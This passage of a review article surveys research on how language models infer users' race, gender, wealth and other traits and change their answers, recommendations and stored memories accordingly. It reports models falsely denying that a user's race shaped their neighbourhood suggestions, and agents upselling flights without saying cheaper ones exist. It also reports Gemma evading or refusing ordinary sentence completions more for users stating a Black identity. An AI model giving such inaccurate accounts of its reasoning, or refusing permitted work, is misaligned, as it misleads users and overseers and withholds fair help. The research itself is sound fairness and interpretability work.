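Inside the models, a weighted sum of the race contrast and the gender contrast reconstructed much of the contrast for both traits together. In Llama the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, whereas plain addition would give weights of 1. Across all models and pairs of traits, the fit averaged 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.44 for the better single contrast. The fit fell to about 0.10 when the contrasts came from a different dialogue in the same condition, which suggests that the pattern was largely specific to each dialogue.

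In the three models that the researchers checked, race and gender cues together changed the films' themes by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if race cues alone moved the themes by 0.20 and gender cues alone by 0.10, both together would move them by about 0.19 to 0.22, not 0.30. Part of the shortfall may arise because each list has room for only five films. In five of Llama's six combinations of race and gender, lists with more race-associated films tended to have fewer gender-associated ones.

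Tests of one trait at a time can miss interactions between traits. When dialogues contained both Black and female cues, Llama recommended many more race-associated films than after neutral dialogues, but hardly any more gender-associated ones. With Black and male cues, the pattern reversed. But only 12 of the 405 interactions tested were statistically significant after correction, and two of the five models had none, so the Llama result is not a general rule about how models treat Black women.

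### Removing a direction

To test whether the models used these contrasts, Yan and colleagues removed them by projection. They averaged the contrasts for a trait over many dialogues, took out the part that overlapped with the other trait, and scaled the result to a length of 1. Then, while the model was writing, they changed its activations:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Here v is the direction and v · h is how much of the activation h lies along it. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), setting α to 1 gives (0, 4), which removes exactly that part. Setting α to 5 gives (−12, 4), which pushes the activation far in the opposite direction.

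The researchers compared projection with an instruction to ignore the trait, using Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. The table shows how each method changed the share of films associated with the trait. A negative number means fewer such films, and a change of 0.2 equals one film in a list of five.

| Model | Traits with cues | Trait to suppress | Projection | Instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
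| Mistral | Race and gender | Gender | −0.169 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race and age | Race | −0.130 | −0.049 |
| Mistral | Gender and age | Gender | −0.039 | +0.053 |
| Llama | Race and gender | Race | −0.030 | +0.025 |
| Llama | Race and gender | Gender | +0.014 | −0.076 |
| Llama | Race and age | Age | +0.018 | −0.073 |

Telling a model to ignore a trait sometimes had the opposite effect. Mistral recommended more gender-associated films when told to ignore gender. Naming the trait may have made it more prominent in the conversation, but the experiment didn't test this.

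On Qwen3-8B, projection had up to 9.2 times the effect of the instruction when measured by themes, partly because the instruction had almost no effect in that case. The results for film labels were more mixed, and on Llama the instruction worked better than projection in four of six settings. The comparison also favours projection because the projection figures in the table use the strength that worked best in each setting.

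Removing one trait without affecting the other was harder still. Projection significantly reduced films associated with the target trait in seven of the 18 settings, and films associated with the other trait stayed the same in only three of those seven. The best case was Mistral with race and gender cues, where suppressing gender changed race-associated films by just 0.004. On Qwen3-8B, suppressing race also reduced age-associated films by 0.104. A single averaged direction is imprecise when each dialogue has its own pattern, and the directions for different traits can overlap in their effects.

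As a control, a random direction of matching size was removed from Qwen3-8B's activations. This did not reduce race-associated films, so that reduction was specific to the race direction. At high strengths, removing the random direction also changed the films' themes, so part of the thematic change at those strengths is general disruption. The models' other abilities declined only slightly. On 500 exam-style questions, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points with exact removal and 2.8 points at the highest strength.

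These interventions are good evidence that some models use the information in the contrast when they choose films, but they don't show that the information is a belief about the user. A dialogue about playground games could lead to children's films just because the topics are related. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this from an inference that the user is a child.

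### Larger models and real conversations

Both main studies used small open-weight models and artificial dialogues. There is some evidence that larger models also infer traits of their users. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a Claude model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions included users' gender or occupation when the context gave clues. Because the descriptions can contain false details, the researchers checked their conclusions by other means.

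An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They traced the behaviour to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses were still in the original language.

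In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied recognisable individuals instead of demographic groups. They told 24 models that the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Twenty-two of the models were less confident with her than with ordinary users that they would do what they had just said they would do. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in under 3% of their written reasoning, so reading the reasoning would rarely reveal the effect.

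Probes trained on artificial conversations may be less reliable on natural ones. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on explicit cues, in the style of *Reading Between the Prompts*, and tested them with a score that runs from 0 to 1 and weights every group equally. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.70. The natural test used the model's own multiple-choice guess about the user as the correct answer, rather than the user's actual identity. The results therefore suggest that a model represents a stated identity differently from an inferred one.

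The most direct check is *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Reading Between the Prompts*. It used about 34,500 conversations between real people and chatbots, along with the traits those people had reported. Probes on Gemma and Llama generally beat simple baselines in some of the later layers, but not by much. Even when choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing would score about 50 out of 100, the best probes reached only around 70. Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, had to name seven traits from a single conversation. It did better than always picking the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

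The answers still varied with the conversation, but mostly because of its topic. When the researchers added a salary question to the end of each conversation, Gemma's recommendations for two users from the same group differed by $1,494 on average if they had discussed the same topic and $1,678 if they had discussed different ones. For users from different groups, the figures were $1,508 and $1,681. Changing the topic added more than $170 to the average difference, while changing the group added $14 at most.

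A gap between groups can arise even when the model makes no guess about the user. Conversations about job searches led to lower salary recommendations, and younger people had more of those conversations. Younger users could therefore receive lower figures even if the model never inferred their age, and correcting its internal representation of them would not close that gap. The participants were paid to chat. The models saw only one conversation from each participant at a time, which gave them less information about the user than a chatbot with months of stored conversations would have.

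## How answers and advice change with the user's identity

A model can have little information about its users and still give different groups different answers, so researchers also compare the answers directly. Eloundou and colleagues did this on a large scale by comparing ChatGPT's answers to users with different names. OpenAI released the study in October 2024, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

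### Names in ChatGPT

Real requests are private, so the researchers had GPT-4o read most of them. They removed personal details from about a million opening messages and had GPT-4o sort the messages into nine domains, such as employment and travel, and 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter. They set aside about two thirds of the messages because they didn't fit any of these categories.

The researchers also used GPT-4o as the judge when they compared answers given to users with female and male names. They themselves worked with totals and short labels such as "debug code". The people who rated answers to check GPT-4o's judgments saw only requests from public collections.

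OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the judge found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, excluding differences expected by chance. For GPT-4o-mini, which was widely used at the time, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was a fraction of 1% in every domain. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, did worst. Older models reached about 1% in some domains, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

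Writing a story produced more stereotypes than any other task. OpenAI found that open-ended tasks with long answers were generally more likely to contain one. This is probably because the model has to invent a story's hero, occupation and plot, and the user's name may be one of the few details it has to go on. A maths problem, by contrast, has the same solution whoever asks. Longer answers also have more places where a stereotype can appear.

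Many differences between answers were not harmful stereotypes. For example, users with female-sounding names more often got stories with female protagonists, which some of them may like. Across 100,000 random chats, the judge found no significant difference by gender or race in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality. But in 53% of pairs, it rated the answer to the user with a female-sounding name as using more general, layman-friendly language, where 50% would mean no difference. People's ratings of simple language agreed only weakly with the judge's, so this result is less certain than the one for stereotypes.

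A name is very weak evidence of how much someone knows, so a real difference in need can't justify giving women simpler explanations. It is harder to tell whether users' preferences justify the difference in protagonists. To find out, researchers would have to show users both stories without saying which one was meant for them, and ask which they preferred.

OpenAI was testing its own product. Outsiders can repeat the parts of the study that used public requests, but they can't rerun the analysis of private chats. The results also describe models that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

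OpenAI still runs a version of the test, described in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026). It uses more than 600 prompts chosen because they often drew biased answers from GPT-4o-mini. The user gives a name, such as Ashley or Brian, and then asks for something like a fairytale. GPT-4o is still the judge. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101, compared with 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant. The confidence intervals overlap, so the scores show no clear progress or decline across the three models.

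As a rate, 0.0101 is about 1%, ten times the 2024 average. But this doesn't show that ChatGPT has become more biased, because the requests were different and dividing by ten is only a rough adjustment.

### Stated race and hinted race

Users often reveal more than a name. One student asking which universities to consider might write "keep in mind, I am Black", while another might only mention volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The first student probably wants the chatbot to consider race, but the second hasn't asked it to.

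Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, compared these situations using about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The fictional users were Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. They asked the models to recommend American universities or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some stated their race, some mentioned things associated with a racial group, some wrote in a dialect, and some gave no sign of their identity.

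The researchers used government statistics to look up the racial make-up of each recommended place, then averaged the percentage of residents who were of the user's race. For example, if a Black user got three neighbourhoods where 10%, 20% and 60% of residents were Black, the average would be 30%.

Recommendations changed most when users stated their race, except for white users, whose recommendations stayed close to those for users who gave no identity. Mentioning activities and organisations associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect alone had little or no effect on which places the models recommended, but it changed how they described those places. Users with the same worries about cost heard more about lenient admissions if they wrote in a Hispanic-associated dialect, and more about part-time work if they wrote in a Black-associated one.

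The researchers then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users, grouped by the model's reply.

| Model | Said race had an influence | Said it had none | User gave no identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini | 37.8% | 15.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
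| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |

The second and third columns would be about equal if the denials were accurate, but they differ, so at least some of the denials were false. When users had only hinted at their race, models acknowledged an influence at most 7.7% of the time. Kantharuban and colleagues describe this as obfuscation and argue that chatbots should disclose such influences. But a false denial doesn't show that a model is deliberately hiding something, because the model may be unable to report what shaped its earlier answer. The discrepancy can be tiny. When GPT-4o Mini denied that race had influenced its university recommendations to Black users, the average share of Black students at those universities was 11.18%, against 11.17% when no identity was indicated.

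Some of the tailoring may well be useful. A Black student who brings up race may want to hear about historically Black colleges, and leaving them out would make the answer worse. The student who mentioned volunteering might want the same list or might find it presumptuous. Asking real students which recommendations they wanted, and whether race should have counted, would help distinguish useful tailoring from presumptuous tailoring.

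Tailoring can be too narrow even for users who want it. When Black users stated their race, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested contained 7.8% of the cities' Black residents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's suggestions contained more than half. Llama therefore left out most of the options for a user who wants to live in a Black neighbourhood.

### Dialect compared with stated identity

Kantharuban and colleagues measured what models recommended, while Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether a model would help and how negative its answer would be. They asked two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to write short completions for 2,219 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics.

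In half of the conditions, the user was a male sales executive who said he was Black, white or Singaporean. In the others, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African-American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English. The sentence to complete was the same each time.

Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when users stated a Black identity than when they stated a white one. In the researchers' statistical model, refusals nearly disappeared when users wrote in dialect, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak".

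The raw counts give little support to that name's suggestion that dialect switches off a safety filter. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright refusals on policy grounds. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Gemma evaded 4% of requests in standard English without a biography and 5% of those in African-American English, so African-American English didn't reduce evasions. It evaded fewer than 1% of requests in Singlish. The rate was about 29% for the user who said he was Black and about 19% for the profiles that stated a white or Singaporean identity, so most of the increase came with the biography itself, whatever identity it mentioned.

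The extra 7.5 points for Black users are still hard to defend. The task was the same for everyone, and being Black doesn't mean a user must supply more of a sentence about anarchism before a model can finish it.

The dialect answers were also slightly more negative. Haq and Saldías scored each answer with a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to present its subject negatively, then subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. Compared with standard English without a biography, African-American English raised this difference by 0.006 and Singlish by 0.016. A more negative answer can be the better one. For example, the models mentioned the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr.'s conviction and prison sentence when the instruction was in dialect, but used vague terms such as "legal trouble" when users stated a Black or Singaporean identity.

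The researchers wrote the dialect instructions themselves, with help from language models, and packed each single-sentence instruction with well-known markers. Speakers of these dialects may write quite differently. The experiment also covers only how models answer dialect speakers, not the prejudice that dialect can trigger in decisions about other people.

### Wording associated with women

Some habits of writing are less obvious than dialect. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied wording that earlier research had found to be more common among women: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" instead of "I".

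The two researchers, both at Johns Hopkins University, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once with these features and once in the more direct style associated with men. They sent both versions to GPT-4 and to Gemma, Mistral and Llama models. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites asked for the same thing as the original.

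For emails, all four models answered the women-associated version with shorter words and more readable text. The pattern was weaker for job applications, where Mistral showed hardly any difference, and weakest for the 27 resignation letters. GPT-4's answers to the women-associated prompts were also less formal. The answers didn't differ significantly in politeness or confidence, even though those prompts contained at least seven times as many politeness markers.

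Van Koevering and Field tested whether the models were just copying the user's style by measuring how well the complexity of a prompt predicted the complexity of the answer. Prompt complexity explained at most 34% of the variation, and usually much less. Van Koevering told Human Resources Director that mirroring accounted for a third or less (*AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, 2026).

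This test is weaker than it seems because it measures how much of the variation across all answers copying explains, not how much of the gap between the two versions. The prompts differed in formality by 15 points. If each point moved the answer by only 0.1 points, copying would still produce a gap of 1.5 points, even if it explained little of the variation from one email to the next. A second, more relevant analysis tested whether hedges and similar features that carried over into the answers could account for the gap. They explained only part of it, and only on a few measures, so some of the effect seems to go beyond repeating the user's words.

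The difference might also reflect what the user asked for. In one of the paper's examples, the direct prompt asks the model to compose an email, while the other begins "Let's compose an email together". The model responds to the second by offering to help and proposing a first draft, which is a reasonable reading of "together". Plain writing is also often better at work. Researchers could test whether women who write this way are worse off by having colleagues or employers rate the finished emails without seeing the prompts. So far, the evidence comes from an AI judge, which Van Koevering reports usually rated the answers to the men-associated prompts as more authoritative and competent.

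The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a typical woman's request because it inserted several features at once. In WildChat, the conversation dataset the requests came from, only about 5% of full-sentence prompts contain hedges and fewer than 1% contain tag questions. Men who write this way would presumably get the same plainer answers.

Adding a male or female name, by contrast, had virtually no effect, so a name test like OpenAI's would have missed the difference.

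### Flights and insurance for richer and poorer users

Suppose the marketing manager asks an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act for him) to find a flight to his job interview. The agent can read his email, including a statement from his investment fund. He tells it only that he has a meeting in Chicago.

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested what agents do with such information. The researchers, from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, ran 325,000 trials with 13 models. They created 32 fictional users, all called Alex, with every combination of five two-way traits:

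- wealthy or in financial trouble;
- in a senior or an entry-level job;
- healthy or chronically ill;
- settled or going through a major life change;
- living in a rich or a poor neighbourhood.

Because every combination appeared once, the wealthy and the poor users were identical on average in everything else. Each agent picked five options from the same list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. The researchers then calculated:

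gap = average price suggested to wealthy users − average price suggested to users in financial trouble

Eight of the 13 models suggested more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with enough valid results. The table shows some of the gaps when agents could look up the user's full profile. The last column gives the average effect size, including doctoral programmes. Effect size is the gap divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the prices.

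| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Average effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | 0.03 |

The two smallest models had small gaps for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's financial information in only 30% of trials, while GPT-5-nano found it but made little use of it.

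A wealthy traveller may prefer a direct flight or a better seat, and someone in financial trouble may be glad to see the cheapest fares first. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that when the user states no preference, their experiment can't show whether the suggestions help or harm.

They therefore ran trials in which the user asked for the cheapest flight, which leaves much less room for users' needs to differ. The gap then fell to $20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21 for GPT-5. Most of these two models' original gap could come from guesses about preferences that they drop when the user states one. Gemini 2.5 Flash still suggested flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. Both groups had asked for the cheapest flight, so the higher prices can't be a service to wealthy users. Giving a maximum price in dollars worked better than the word "cheapest" and almost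 closed the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models rarely told users that they had weighed cost against other factors. They usually suggested the more expensive flight without mentioning that a cheaper one was available.

Suggested prices rose more for wealthy users than they fell for poor ones. Compared with suggestions from an agent that knew nothing about the user, suggested flights cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor ones. When users stated no preference about price, suggestions for wealthy users moved up 36 percentiles in the price ranking, while those for poor users hardly changed. This looks like upselling, but if the uninformed agents were already suggesting fairly cheap options, prices had little room to fall.

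Agents could also infer a user's wealth from email. When they had the whole inbox but no profile, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as with the profile. For some models, the gap was larger when they could open only a few messages than when they had the full inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of $175 after two emails and $91 with the full inbox. When it could open only two, it nearly always chose the two about money. In the full inbox, the other messages may have diluted that information.

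Blocking the financial part of the profile reduced the flight gap to about $20 or less for the capable models. Blocking other traits often didn't help. With employment blocked, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial information that remained.

The trials used invented users, an invented catalogue and single requests, and each user was either clearly rich or clearly poor. Real people's finances are less clear-cut, which would probably make the gap smaller. OpenAI responded that the version of ChatGPT in the tests differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). A trial that let real people with different incomes choose from the full list would show whether the agents' choices matched their preferences.

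### Financial advice to Indian users

In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) had GPT-4o give fictional users financial advice and estimate their wealth, income and savings before and after following it. Unlike the agents in the flight study, which had information about the user's wealth, GPT-4o received no financial figures and had to make them up. Mahajan collected 31,734 answers in three sets. The first varied gender, age, education, employment and whether the user lived in a city or a village. The second added caste, and the third used the user's district.

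In the first set, GPT-4o assumed that men started with an average of 264,700 rupees, 60% more than the 165,400 it assumed for women. After the advice, the men's average was 47% higher. But a few very large estimates dominate these averages. GPT-4o assumed that users aged 70 started with about 50 times the wealth of users aged 25. The median was 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women before the advice, and 120,000 and 100,000 after it. The advice therefore seems to help women catch up when measured by averages, but the gap between medians grew from 8% to 20%.

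When the prompt named the user's district, the gender gap in average starting resources was only 2.5%. Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on gender when it doesn't know where someone lives, but age could also explain the change. The district set has only enough answers for one age per district, while the first set covered ages 18 to 70 and had an especially large gender gap at 70. (Mahajan writes that the caste set had the fixed age, but the published counts show that it was the district set.) A fair test would compare users of the same age with and without a district.

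Caste also made a clear difference. India officially recognizes Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes as entitled to special support because of historical disadvantage. The model predicted that users from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes would have about 113,000 to 114,000 rupees less after its advice than users in the General category. For Other Backward Classes, the difference was 72,600 rupees.

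The advice itself is harder to assess. In a judge model's ratings, men were more often told about investing and starting a business, and women about saving, self-help groups and working from home, but a keyword count showed little difference in topics. Eloundou and colleagues found that judge models can exaggerate such differences when told which answer went to whom, so the keyword result is a reason for caution about the judge's ratings. Mahajan also reports that the wording of men's and women's answers had an average similarity of 0.44, on a scale where 1 means the same mix of words. Without a baseline for how much answers vary when gender stays the same, that figure is weak evidence of a gender effect.

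Women in India have lower incomes than men on average, and the estimates broadly followed known economic patterns, so a model predicting an unknown woman's finances might be right to guess lower. But the user wanted advice, and a good adviser would ask what she earns. If GPT-4o advises her to save small sums because it assumes she is poor, the advice could be wrong for her even when the assumption is right for most women. A test could rule out a difference in need by stating the same income, savings and goals for men and women. Any remaining gap in the advice would be much harder to justify.

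SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) describes two relevant studies. Foltyn and Olsson compared 33 models and found an average gender gap of 1.8 percentage points in the share of money the models recommended putting in stocks. That is $180 of every $10,000, much less than the 60% in Mahajan's averages suggests. Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 American adults describe their finances and ask for advice, and sent most of the requests to GPT-5.2. They calculated that following the answers would bring most people closer to what economists recommend. Advice can be useful overall and still differ unfairly between groups.

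### Why some gaps are tiny and others large

The results differ so much partly because the studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Cue | Request | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Stored name | Real requests of many kinds | Harmful stereotype in about 0.1% of cases |
| Haq and Saldías | African-American English instead of standard English | Complete a sentence | 0.006 more negative, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
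| Kantharuban and colleagues | Black identity, stated or hinted | Suggest neighbourhoods | 4.6 points more Black residents when Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied any influence |
| Mahajan | Gender | Estimate finances and give advice | 60% between averages, 8% between medians |
| Priyanshu and colleagues | Detailed financial profile | Suggest flights | $198 for Claude Opus 4.8 |

A few of these results can be compared by effect size. If prices follow a bell curve, Claude Opus 4.8's average effect size of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen wealthy user would get more expensive suggestions than a randomly chosen poor one about 73% of the time. For GPT-5.5, with an effect size of 0.26, this would happen about 57% of the time. ChatGPT's simpler language for women, at 53%, corresponds to an effect size of about 0.11. Mahajan's 60% gap in average starting wealth in India comes to about 0.13, because the estimates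 varied so widely within each gender. That is closer to OpenAI's small effect than to the largest one in the flight study.

A cue about the user matters most when it is obviously connected to the request, as a bank balance is to what someone can pay for a flight. A first name is irrelevant to most questions people ask a chatbot, but Born and colleagues found that it can matter much more in a salary negotiation.

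Averaging over all kinds of requests also makes an effect look smaller. Suppose a name can influence only 2% of requests, and the chatbot gives a stereotyped answer to 5% of those. The overall rate would be only 0.1%. Researchers who test only salary advice or flight bookings leave out the other 98%. Their results are a better guide to what can happen to a user at an important moment, while OpenAI's average is a better guide to a typical chat.

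Results also depend on how a study measures difference. If a chatbot tells Todd to ask for $103,000 and Claire to ask for $100,000, a judge would probably find both answers clear and helpful, and might see no stereotype in either. Comparing the figures would show a $3,000 gap. OpenAI's finding of equal quality is therefore compatible with the salary gaps that Born and colleagues measured.

The flight study tested much newer models than OpenAI's 2024 study and found some of the largest effects, so the age of the models doesn't explain the pattern. Within the GPT-5 family, the gap in flight prices grew with model size, from $13 for GPT-5-nano to $74 for GPT-5-mini and $107 for GPT-5. GPT-5.5, a later model, had a gap of $92.

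## What chatbots remember about users and how memory shifts answers

If a marketing manager told a chatbot about a job offer last week, it may have stored the employer, the city and the salary he hopes for. It may also have stored his complaints about older colleagues. These memories can affect an answer even when his current question reveals nothing about him.

### How a memory reaches the model

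Remembering a user doesn't change the model itself. A separate system keeps text about the user and adds some of it to the prompt. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe four steps:

1. The system extracts facts and preferences from a conversation, such as "User has a job offer in Chicago".
2. It stores them outside the model.
3. When the user sends a new request, it retrieves the stored items that seem related.
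4. It puts those items into the prompt along with the request, and the model responds to all of it.

For the third step, many systems compare the meaning of the request with the meaning of each stored item. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this by turning both into lists of numbers and calculating:

similarity = (q · h) / (‖q‖ ‖h‖)

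Here q is the request and h is a stored conversation. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if q is (1, 2), a conversation at (2, 4) scores 1 and one at (2, −1) scores 0. In the main tests, the system added the three conversations with the highest scores to the prompt.

A memory can share a topic with the user's question and still be irrelevant to the answer. When the manager asks about the job offer, a similarity search could retrieve his complaints about older colleagues because they also concern work, but they have no bearing on which terms he should negotiate.

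ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024 and has changed twice since, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains. The first version kept a list of short notes called saved memories, which ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and determines what to carry forward. In June 2026 it began rolling out a more capable memory built on dreaming, starting with paying users in the United States.

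The new system also revises its stored memories. After a trip to Singapore, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has gathered, and tell it when to bring up a topic. A separate feature, memory sources, lists the information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

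OpenAI says a good memory carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. All three criteria involve making good use of what is stored, so a chatbot could do well on them and still bring the user's background into answers where it doesn't belong.

### What ChatGPT had written down

OpenAI doesn't publish its users' memories, but European law lets people request the data a company holds about them. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who requested their histories and donated them. The researchers looked for traces of the "bio" tool, which ChatGPT uses to save notes, and found 2,050 notes in 65 of the 80 histories. In the conversations that produced any notes, about 9% of the user's messages triggered one.

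Users had asked for only 84 of the notes, and ChatGPT wrote the other 96% unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they could have missed requests phrased differently. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got a similar result from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings, and still classed over 95% of those users' notes as unprompted. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT may save useful details on its own.

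Personal data, as European law defines it, appeared in 28% of the notes. Names were the most common kind, followed by details of the user's economic, social or cultural identity. About 7% of the 2,050 notes, or roughly 143, contained data from the law's most sensitive categories, usually about health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks, but users requested only 84 of the notes. Even if all 84 were sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 other sensitive notes unasked. These shares are approximate, because GPT-4o sorted the notes and agreed with the researchers' labels only 74% of the time.

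A larger share, 52%, held psychological details, such as one user's fear of failure in major career decisions. The category is broad enough to include a user's remark that their hair looked like a basket of bananas, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the notes were intimate. Nearly three quarters of the psychological notes recorded a wish, preference or goal, and only 14% recorded an emotion.

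The study reports that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said, based on how many of each memory's words also appeared in the user's history. That history included earlier memories, so one mistaken memory could make the next look well supported. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

As a better test of accuracy, Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each note followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, a user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the weakly supported note that they liked Nirvana. Some of the unsupported notes may have been correct, because users had uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't see.

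A note can also mislead even when it stays close to the user's words. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's notes recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. If a user asks about a few bad nights, ChatGPT might then advise them for years as if they had insomnia.

Both studies examined the notes that the bio tool saved. Dreaming builds memory differently, so the figures may not apply to ChatGPT's current system.

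### Accurate notes and invented profiles

GPT-4o rated about nine in ten of the donated notes as at least logical inferences. In an August 2026 study of fictional users, Sun and colleagues judged 41.6% of models' claims about the user to be unsupported. These results can both be true because the donated notes show what ChatGPT recorded after someone told it something, while the study of fictional users shows what models add when they must write a finished text from three facts.

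The type of text made a large difference, as this table shows.

| Request | Fabricated claims | Stereotyped claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the user's apartment | 38.0% | 19.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 40.4% | 7.8% |
| Identify what stresses the user most | 30.7% | 9.1% |
| Plan a weekend trip | 28.5% | 10.2% |
| Write a dating profile | 24.0% | 4.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 18.3% | 8.8% |

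A note can leave out whatever the user hasn't mentioned, and a stated interest in rock climbing is enough for a model to suggest a chalk bag as a gift. But a letter of recommendation has to contain achievements, so a model that knows only someone's job and hobbies will either invent some or write a letter with little in it.

The same models did much better when Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could infer from the three facts and give evidence for each inference. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences incorrect. Much of the invention therefore seems to come from the writing task rather than from an inability to work out what the facts support.

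The rate of unsupported claims was 44.8% for users who fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and 37.0% for users who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. All 12 models showed this gap. Perhaps models have more stock details to add when a person is a familiar type.

Invented details could also get into memory. In a small pilot, models updated a profile of each of two fictional users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred traits to 125, while GPT-5.4-nano's hardly grew. The growth proves little, because the models were instructed to keep earlier entries. The lack of correction is more worrying. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in the profile of a user who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. OpenAI designed dreaming to update facts that go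 out of date, which is different from correcting guesses that were wrong from the start.

### Emotional reasoning for advantaged and disadvantaged users

Even accurate memories can make answers worse. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personalization Trap* (ACL 2026), using questions about other people's emotions.

The researchers started with 30 user profiles and wrote two versions of each. The advantaged version gave the user wealth, useful connections or a prestigious job, such as a full professorship at Stanford. The disadvantaged version might make the same person an adjunct at a regional university. They put one version into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and gave the model a standard test of emotional understanding.

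In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy. Kevin isn't the user, so the user's wealth should make no difference. The researchers also removed nine of the 42 questions because at least a fifth of the human reviewers thought the answer might depend on someone's background.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 15 models.

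| Model | No profile | Advantaged profile | Disadvantaged profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
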